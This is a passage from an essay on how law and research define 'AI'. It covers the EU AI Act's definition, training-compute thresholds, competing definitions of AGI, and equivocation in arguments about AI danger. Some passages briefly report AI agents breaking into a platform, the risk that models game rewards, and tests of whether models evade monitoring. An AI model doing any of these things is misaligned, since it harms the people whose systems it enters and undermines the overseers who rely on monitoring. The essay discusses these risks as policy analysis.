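6. Its outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Those outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

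Three of the earlier test cases come out like this:

| Element | Credit score | Deep Blue | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts after deployment | No, but need not | No, but need not | Usually no, but need not |
| Objective | Small error on past loans | Winning | Predicting text, then earning rewards in later training |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
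| Output | A prediction | A decision | Content |
| Influence | Who gets a loan | The game | Whatever the reader does with the text |

Nearly all software passes six of these tests. Even a pocket calculator runs on a machine and works out a sum that nobody specified in advance. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on inference, which the Commission calls an indispensable condition.

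"Infer" can refer to two things. A system in use infers an output from an input, and in a loose sense a calculator does too. While people are building a system, it can also derive a model from data or draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission reads the Act's phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to this building phase. Language models therefore meet this condition, and the guidelines use models that learn to predict the next piece of text as an example. They meet it even though their weights stay fixed after training, which made them a hard case for Pei Wang's definition.

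Chess programs are harder to classify. A traditional one uses a method called minimax, which values each move by the opponent's reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program has two possible moves. After move A, the opponent can reply in ways that leave the program with a score of 9 or −5, and after move B with 2 or 1. A is therefore worth −5 and B is worth 1, so the program plays B. The scores come from a formula that people wrote, and a real program looks many moves further ahead.

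The Commission excludes such a chess program from the definition because the program applies predefined rules and learns nothing from data. Yet the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques and give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, although those systems learned nothing from data either. If rules taken from doctors count as encoded knowledge, rules taken from a grandmaster's advice about pawns should count too.

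Recital 12, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons" but includes those that reason from encoded knowledge, which people also define. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm commentary, describes this contradiction as "replicated and magnified" in the guidelines.

On the Commission's reading, Deep Blue was not AI, as IBM also said in 1997, but a chess program that learned by playing against itself would be. The distinction might matter for workers' legal protection if an employer used the same kind of search as Deep Blue to assign shifts.

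### Four kinds of exclusion

The guidelines leave out four kinds of system, with examples:

- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a machine-learning model that approximates clouds and turbulence to speed up a weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as a database query, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of sales by region
- classical heuristics, such as the chess program
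- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

It's hard to find one principle behind these exclusions. The Commission excludes the weather model, which might be a large neural network, because of the job it does, and the chess program because of its method. It excludes the temperature forecast because it performs no better than a basic statistical rule, while granting that such a system may technically use machine learning. According to the law-firm commentary, the examples have no obvious underlying logic. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which wants stricter rules than most companies do, made much the same complaint in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

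One sentence in the guidelines comes close to making the AI effect official. The Commission suggests that if people have used a system in an established way for many years, this is a sign that it does only basic data processing. Age is a poor guide to this, since neural networks have read cheques since the 1990s and the Commission still counts deep learning as AI. If officials applied the test consistently, the law would eventually stop covering today's language models because people had used them for long enough, even if they were no safer.

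### Is the credit score covered?

The exclusion for optimisation is ambiguous about logistic regression. It covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" traditional optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". This could mean that regression itself is not AI, or only that a tool for speeding up a regression is not AI. Under the second reading, the bank's credit score would still count as AI.

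On the day the guidelines appeared, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that they exclude systems based on logistic regression. According to the more cautious law-firm commentary, regression methods "could" fall outside the definition. The Commission probably meant to exclude all logistic regression systems, since it goes on to say that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. However, a narrower exclusion fits the guidelines' examples better, because they all involve saving computation, which is not why a bank would use a credit-scoring model based on logistic regression. The guidelines also count fraud detectors as AI if they learn from labelled transactions, and a credit-scoring model learns from past loans in the same way.

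The Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a lender that uses an AI system for it will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The Act imposes none of these duties if the lender's system does not count as AI.

Suppose one bank sets the three numbers in its scoring formula by fitting them to past loans, and two loan officers at another bank choose the same three numbers using their own judgment. Any given borrower would get the same score from both banks. The first bank's system derived its model from data, so it is AI unless the exclusion for regression applies. The second bank's system follows rules that people wrote, so it probably isn't AI, although a court might decide that it is because it encodes the officers' expert knowledge.

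One argument for treating the two banks differently is that fitted weights can carry over unfair patterns from past decisions without anyone noticing, whereas the loan officers know what they chose. But the officers may have chosen badly, and unfair treatment harms a borrower just as much when it results from their choices.

The guidelines can't settle the matter, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission also says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that no complete list of AI systems is possible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* promises updates as new cases arise. The Commission didn't propose changing the definition of an AI system in the Digital Omnibus, its November 2025 package of amendments.

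In the Commission's defence, the definition is only the first step in deciding whether the Act's requirements apply. The guidelines say that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, because these depend mainly on what a system is for. It rarely matters whether a spelling checker counts as AI. The definition causes problems when a simple method is used for a sensitive purpose, and credit scoring is one of the most common examples.

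### Regulating risks or conduct

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett thinks lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), he lists requirements for a good legal definition, including that it should not cover cases the law has no reason to cover and that the people bound by it should be able to tell that they are. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements. He would instead start from the risk lawmakers want to reduce and name its sources, which may be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving about in the physical world.

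Defining a law's scope by application works well for the credit score. A law on "automated assessment of creditworthiness" would cover both banks, and no judge would have to ask where the weights came from. It would also exclude the chess program without any argument about minimax. Language models are harder to cover because one model can write a poem, assess a borrower or look for weaknesses in a company's software. A list of applications would have to include every use that could go wrong, and the developer may not know who will use the model or for what. Schuett's third kind of source, capabilities, suits such models better, but officials would need a reliable way to measure capabilities.

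In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, since even careful ones turn out too broad, too narrow or soon irrelevant. They think a California law on social media "bots", for example, is so loosely worded that it could cover people who post from their phones. They advise lawmakers to regulate conduct rather than things. Where the law must tell robots from people, they would mostly let courts decide case by case. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want a regulator to write it and replace it often.

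The law can sometimes address what a system did without deciding whether the system is AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal applied the ordinary law on careless false statements, and it made no difference whether the chatbot was a language model or a list of stored answers.

The tribunal ruled after the passenger had lost money, but it could give the money back. Judging conduct afterwards works poorly when the harm might be a large cyberattack or a new disease. Lawmakers who require tests before release have to specify which developers must run them, so they need a term for the systems the law covers.

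### Counting operations

Several governments have chosen a noun that they can define with a number. They single out models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer carries out to train the model. For a large language model, a common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6 \, N D$$

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training text. For each piece of text, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the weight.

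Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on about 300 billion pieces of text comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion pieces of text comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵. By the same rule, fitting the credit score's three numbers to 10,000 past loans takes about 180,000 operations for each pass through the data, which is far below the legal threshold.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk", so they face extra duties. American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶. These include a 2023 presidential order and the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule described in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The US government has since withdrawn both. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ and counts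 any later fine-tuning towards the total. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the California law adds duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the think tank AEI, reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws.

SB 53 defines an AI model in words much like the OECD's, but hardly anyone needs to argue about the definition, because any model that passes the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is clearly AI.

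Operations are easy to count, and a developer can estimate them before training begins, but they are only a proxy for danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using a threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, for example through notification and testing, and basing the developer's obligations on the results. It also urges regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures.

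Fixed thresholds go out of date in two ways. First, as computing gets cheaper, more models exceed them. Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and the research organisation Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Second, as training methods improve, models below the threshold become more capable. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, by which point it would be below both thresholds. Raising the threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable would let models with that ability fall below it even sooner.

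Within a year of California's law taking effect, its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations was already missing some of the most advanced models, which it was meant to cover. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credits fast progress in training methods.

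ITHome's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* describes an argument by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left one serious incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

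In October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a bill that uses the lower threshold and that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The forecasts support Sacks on the numbers. But a revenue condition like California's would protect most start-ups, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses models that are plainly at the frontier. A low threshold for large companies, with duties that depend on test results, seems better than a high threshold for everyone.

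### Must a policy on "AI" fail?

Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger claim than Schuett. They argue that if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern AI will fail "systematically (and necessarily)".

There are good reasons to think AI systems have no common nature, but governments can still regulate them. Weeds have no common nature either, and governments regulate those. Britain's Weeds Act 1959 names five plants, including ragwort and two kinds of thistle, and allows officials to order a landowner to stop them spreading. A law needs a boundary that people can apply, and the things inside it must cause a problem that the law's rules can reduce.

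Luccioni and LaCroix support their claim with evidence that legal definitions conflict. South Korea and Kazakhstan, for example, define AI by its ability to imitate human thinking, while the EU does not. These differences are a nuisance for companies that sell in several countries, but they don't prevent each country from enforcing its own law. Canada's failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, another of their examples, had a different problem. Legal scholars complained that the bill never defined the "high-impact systems" it was meant to govern. Even a perfect definition of AI would not have fixed this, because the bill would still have needed to say which impacts matter.

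They also complain that the 2023 American order was out of date almost as soon as it took effect, because its reporting duties started at 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's figure shows that the number was a bad long-term guide. But a number can go out of date even when everything it applies to is the same kind of thing, so the problem is with fixed thresholds, not the word "AI".

Luccioni and LaCroix do accept laws aimed at particular applications, such as British and Colorado laws against, respectively, models that generate child sexual abuse material and discrimination by automated hiring systems. The Colorado bill they cite, from 2026, is titled "Automated Decision-Making Technology" and so avoids the disputed term. But much of the EU's AI Act also consists of rules for particular uses. If such rules can succeed under the Colorado bill's title, it's hard to see why they must fail under the title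 "AI Act".

Luccioni and LaCroix could reply that the term "AI" then adds nothing to the EU's law and may do harm. This is right for the credit score, because the definition only exempts some lenders, and the law would protect borrowers better if it applied to every automated score. Luccioni and LaCroix also want courts to make more use of existing law on negligence and consumer protection. That would help borrowers too, because those laws apply whether or not a score counts as AI.

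The EU can't rely on a list of uses alone to regulate the largest language models, because it places duties on their developers before anyone knows what customers will do with them. But these models have a good deal in common, including how developers train them and the wide range of tasks they can do, so a rule about testing them can work even if they share nothing important with a chess program.

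## Do newer terms such as AGI hold still?

Lawmakers single out the most advanced models by the number of operations used to train them, partly because the word "AI" also covers spelling checkers. People who wanted to discuss machines with the full range of human abilities also found the word too broad, so they coined new terms such as "AGI".

This was partly because the field had stopped talking about its original goal. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that textbooks dropped the dream of human-like intelligence after early predictions proved embarrassing. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave the field's goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. Later, companies began to apply "AI" to almost any clever software. Researchers who still had the Dartmouth goal in mind needed another name for it.

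### Four terms and what they measure

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has several definitions. Mark Gubrud gave an early one in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Both of these later definitions require breadth, but the paper's is about mental abilities rather than jobs.

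The term *superintelligence* refers to a level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. He also allowed for superintelligence in a single domain. Erler and Müller give Deep Blue as an example of this narrow kind, although IBM said the machine did not use AI.

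*Transformative AI* is defined by its consequences, without reference to intelligence. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* picks out a kind of agent. A system belongs to his category if it meets three conditions:

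- *advanced capability*: it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy
- *agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world
- *strategic awareness*: that model represents fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings

A system can fit one of these terms without fitting the others:

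| Term | What it measures | A system that would fit this term alone |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as a match for an educated adult | Breadth | A machine that answers any question as well as an educated adult but makes no plans and costs too much to use widely |
| Superintelligence | Level | None, because it would also be an AGI |
| Transformative AI | Consequences | Many narrow programs that together remake industry |
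| Carlsmith's category | Agency, with skills that bring power | An agent that plans well and hacks better than anyone but cannot interpret a picture |

Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" could design dangerous new germs, and "recursive AI" could do all the research needed to build better AI without human help. Someone worried about either may learn little from when AGI arrives, so it makes more sense to watch for the specific ability.

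### The "sparks" dispute

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on experiments with an early version of GPT-4. The model solved unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. When asked to draw a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams, it produced a crude but recognisable one. Bubeck's group concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI.

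According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it amounted to general intelligence. This is mostly right, though outsiders couldn't test the early version or search its training data for similar problems, so they had to accept partly on trust that the tasks were new to it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares the split to an old argument in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Some psychologists attribute this to a single general ability, called *g*, while others think *g* merely summarises many overlapping abilities. Because language models' abilities are so uneven, both sides could look at the same unicorn drawing and reach different conclusions.

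### Levels instead of a line

Later that year Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid a yes-or-no answer. Their *Levels of AGI* rates a system by how well it performs and by how wide a range of tasks it can do. The five levels of performance are:

1. emerging, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
2. competent, at least as good as the median skilled adult
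3. expert, at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
4. virtuoso, at least as good as the top 1%
5. superhuman, better than everyone

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue was a narrow virtuoso, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an "emerging AGI".

Even this careful scheme has proved easy to misread. Aguilera Briones reports that it places the leading language models at "Emerging AGI", whereas *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that it places them in "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI. The framework actually lists them under both, as "Emerging AGI" overall and as "Competent" narrow AI for some tasks, such as writing short essays. It also says that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI. People can therefore cite the framework both for and against the claim that AGI existed in 2023.

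### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" and propose a fixed definition, under which an AI is an AGI if it scores 100 points. They give 10 points to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results rise and fall together. They divide each broad ability into narrower ones, with sample tasks adapted from tests for people.

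| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most informative result is that both models scored zero for storing memories. Neither could remember what someone had told it the day before. Developers compensate by having a model reread a long record of earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a workaround that fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

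The total depends heavily on how one adds up the parts. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the available points that a model earned for ability *i*. A family of averages, called generalised means, has the form

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. The smaller *p* is, the more uneven results lower the score. With *p* = ½, GPT-5 gets 49%, and as *p* approaches 0 its score falls to 0%, because one of its ten results is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the averages for a range of *p* values and gets about 24%.

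None of these numbers is the correct one. A model that can't store memories can still prove theorems, so 0% is far too low, but it can't learn a job over several months as an employee does, so 57% may be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can hide a crippling weakness, and they recommend reporting all ten results. They also concede that their 100% describes an unusually proficient adult, which means that many people with a college degree would fall short of AGI.

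The score can still drift because the definition specifies tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, and graders may use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers, but a grader in 2028 may choose harder questions than one in 2025. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no later models.

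### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For several years, their partnership included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for such an agreement.

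In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can make billions without being generally intelligent. Equally, a system could be generally intelligent and earn nothing because its makers gave it away. Because the agreement required only the ability to generate the profits, somebody still had to judge whether a system had that ability.

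Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried it would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would now have access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had confirmed AGI.

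The clause ended on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) published new terms that day, under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. A person familiar with Microsoft's position says in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) that the company gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty". The two companies had tried to settle what counted as AGI with a sum of money and then with a panel of judges, but eventually found it easier to stop relying on the term.

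### Has AGI arrived?

People also argue about whether AGI already exists. Aguilera Briones tests a strong version of the claim that it does, in which current systems count as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under a definition based on performance, but not under DeepMind's levels, the ten-part score or definitions based on learning. Definitions based on economic value can't settle it without evidence that machines are replacing workers. He did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might change some of the verdicts.

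Whether GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. It is an AGI by the performance definition, because it clearly outperforms most educated adults on many written tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5, had already earned full marks for reading, writing and mathematics from Hendrycks and colleagues. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. His organisation's test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar environments, similar to small video games, where it has to work out what to do without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which is nowhere near AGI by Chollet's standard.

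The two verdicts are compatible because one is about what a model can do after training on an enormous amount of text, and the other is about how it handles something it has never met. Legg and Hutter disagreed with Pei Wang over much the same issue. Most people who ask whether AGI has arrived probably want to know both things, so they need two separate answers.

Chollet's tests have also changed, and the third version is now the one that counts as evidence against AGI. The best entry in the 2025 competition for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, solved 24% of its private problems. By 2026, OpenAI's next model had scored above 90% on both of the first two versions, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

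Chollet has kept the definition he published in 2019 while replacing the tests, so this is not quite the AI effect, though it looks like it. He has said he would stop when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, which is when he would say AGI is here. AI as Elaine Rich defined it would then have almost nothing left to study. Until then, Chollet's tests have to keep changing, so a low score on the latest one is good evidence that a gap remains but poor evidence of how much progress came before it.

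Vague terms also make forecasts hard to compare. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds for the full automation of labour by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because jobs consist of tasks.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article, quotes two predictions from the autumn of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away, while Jack Clark of Anthropic expected AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. Both could be right, because a machine might do better science than a laureate and still be unable to learn an office job. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), complains that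 AGI has become a term of hype and proposes a new version of Turing's test for it. If "intelligence" is an essentially contested concept, as Gallie's account suggests, another test will help people say what they mean without settling their disagreement.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a numerical measure for some purposes that terms such as AGI serve poorly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on November 22 that companies agree on shared limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other measurements. They would cross each limit only after improving their ability to monitor their models. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, again with perplexity as a measure. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence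 to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Suppose a model reads a text of *n* pieces, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next at step *i*. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

If a model assigns the correct next word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 in three successive steps, its perplexity is 4. This means its uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and lower is better for both.

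Perplexity has advantages over a term like AGI. Anyone with the model and the test text can calculate it, whatever they think intelligence is. It also improves on the compute thresholds in current laws, because perplexity falls when a company trains a model more efficiently, even if the number of operations stays the same.

But perplexity doesn't show where human ability lies. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict the next piece of a text less well than even a small version of GPT-3, so by perplexity alone, machines passed people years ago. A company that wants to limit how far AI exceeds people has to know which abilities come with which perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

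Scores are also hard to compare between companies because models divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes the scores. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The report adds that OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

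Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss curve and several objections. The most important is that loss measures only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning from rewards, can make a model far more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

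| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. OpenAI's graph shows the same mismatch between score and capability over a longer period. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 scores about as well as GPT-4, despite almost three years of obvious progress.

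Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it becomes a limit, and fears that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model may learn to get high scores instead of doing what its developers wanted. The cap could make this more likely, even though it is meant to allow time to solve such problems.

These objections show that perplexity is insufficient, but it may still be useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much recent progress perplexity misses. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a cap would slow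 progress by half at most. Anything close to that would still be a large effect for a cap based on a single number.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, outside auditors who work within the companies, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Capability tests will need replacing as models master them, as Chollet's did. Evasion tests are more likely to stay relevant because they measure whether people can still reliably monitor a model, which is what OpenAI wants its first limit to be about. Running them doesn't require deciding whether the model is an AGI.

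## How does the word "AI" shape arguments that AI is dangerous?

Engineers can test whether a model evades monitoring without deciding whether it is an AGI, but people who argue in public about whether AI is dangerous seldom avoid such disputed terms. Many use "AI" in one sense at the start of an argument and in another by the end, an error logicians call *equivocation*. The shift is easy to miss because "AI" can mean a technique, a product, a research field or a machine that nobody has built yet.

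In his last column on AI for Communications of the ACM, Haigh offers a way to notice the label's effect by imagining that neural network researchers had never adopted the name "artificial intelligence". Anyone who warned that "large language models will kill us all" would face the awkward question "how, exactly?", which few people ask about AI because the *Terminator* films are so familiar. Haigh aims this at people who raise the alarm, but arguments on both sides can be tested the same way, by replacing "AI" with a description of the systems in question and checking whether each step is still believable.

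### "It's only statistics"

One common reassurance goes like this:

1. AI is only statistics.
2. Statistics can't attack anybody.
3. So AI can't be a threat.

The argument that AI can't attack anybody because it is only statistics uses "statistics" in two senses. "AI is only statistics", like Ted Chiang's "applied statistics", describes how developers make a system, while "statistics can't attack anybody" is true of published averages and tables. The conclusion is about what a finished system does once a company has connected it to email accounts and other computers. Stated without the words "AI" and "statistics", the argument is that a program can't break into a computer because its developers set its weights by fitting data. Hardly anyone would accept that reasoning, which would also imply that a missile's guidance system can't help destroy a target because it only does arithmetic.

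A better version names something that a statistical model lacks. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reviews a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone. The reviewer replies that language models predict text but don't pursue goals and can't act in the world, just as Google Maps predicts how long a drive will take but can't drive the car. This is a reasonable argument because a system without lasting goals or any means of acting would be much less dangerous. But companies have been giving models goals and ways to act. The reviewer expects this to be harmless because engineers write an agent's planning parts by hand, using methods they understand. This is no longer true of the leading agents. Developers now reward models for completing long tasks, so training shapes how they plan as well as how they predict.

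People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of thinking a system is more dangerous because it is called AI. A program that finds tumours in scans doesn't become more dangerous when its maker starts to advertise it as AI.

### Machines in stories

Another argument leads to alarm:

1. In stories, AI turns against people.
2. Companies are building AI.
3. So the thing they are building may turn against people.

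In science fiction, an AI is a character with a will of its own, while companies use the term for a category of product. Bender traces the characters back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot". Bender also observes that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on what their audience knows from science fiction. According to Haigh, fictional AIs mostly try to kill us, though some leave for another star system or manipulate us kindly.

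One argument that AI is dangerous relies on using the word "AI" for both robots in films and programs that predict text. Without the word, the argument is that such a program may rebel because invented people made of metal do. The films are not evidence for this, since writers choose rebellion because an obedient machine would make a dull plot.

Stories can also make people trust a machine too much. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was murderous but boasted that its kind had never made a mistake. Haigh thinks people brought this expectation of accuracy to ChatGPT. One of them was the lawyer Steven Schwartz, who submitted a brief full of court cases that the chatbot had made up. When the other side objected, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too.

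Few people who have written at length about the danger of AI base their arguments on science fiction. Dismissing the danger because it sounds like science fiction is no better than basing an argument on stories, since novels described atomic bombs and trips to the Moon before either was real. The stories might still matter, because language models train on text that includes them and could learn to imitate the villains. Researchers could test this by changing the training data.

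### Decades of disappointment

People who doubt the warnings often point to the field's record:

1. For decades, AI has failed to do what people predicted.
2. The warnings are predictions about AI.
3. So the warnings will turn out wrong too.

Haigh calls disappointment the main theme of the field's history up to the early 2000s, apart from a brief boom in expert systems. Programs that did well on small laboratory problems failed on real ones. But in those years "AI" mostly meant rules that people wrote by hand, while the warnings about AI's dangers concern neural networks. Haigh contrasts the heuristic search of the earlier era, which rarely left the laboratory, with the statistical prediction of the later one, which large companies use widely. He writes that in the 2010s the new tools "exceeded expectations in one application after another". The shared label can make the failure of expert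 systems to satisfy their buyers in 1988 look like evidence that agents built on neural networks will never be dangerous.

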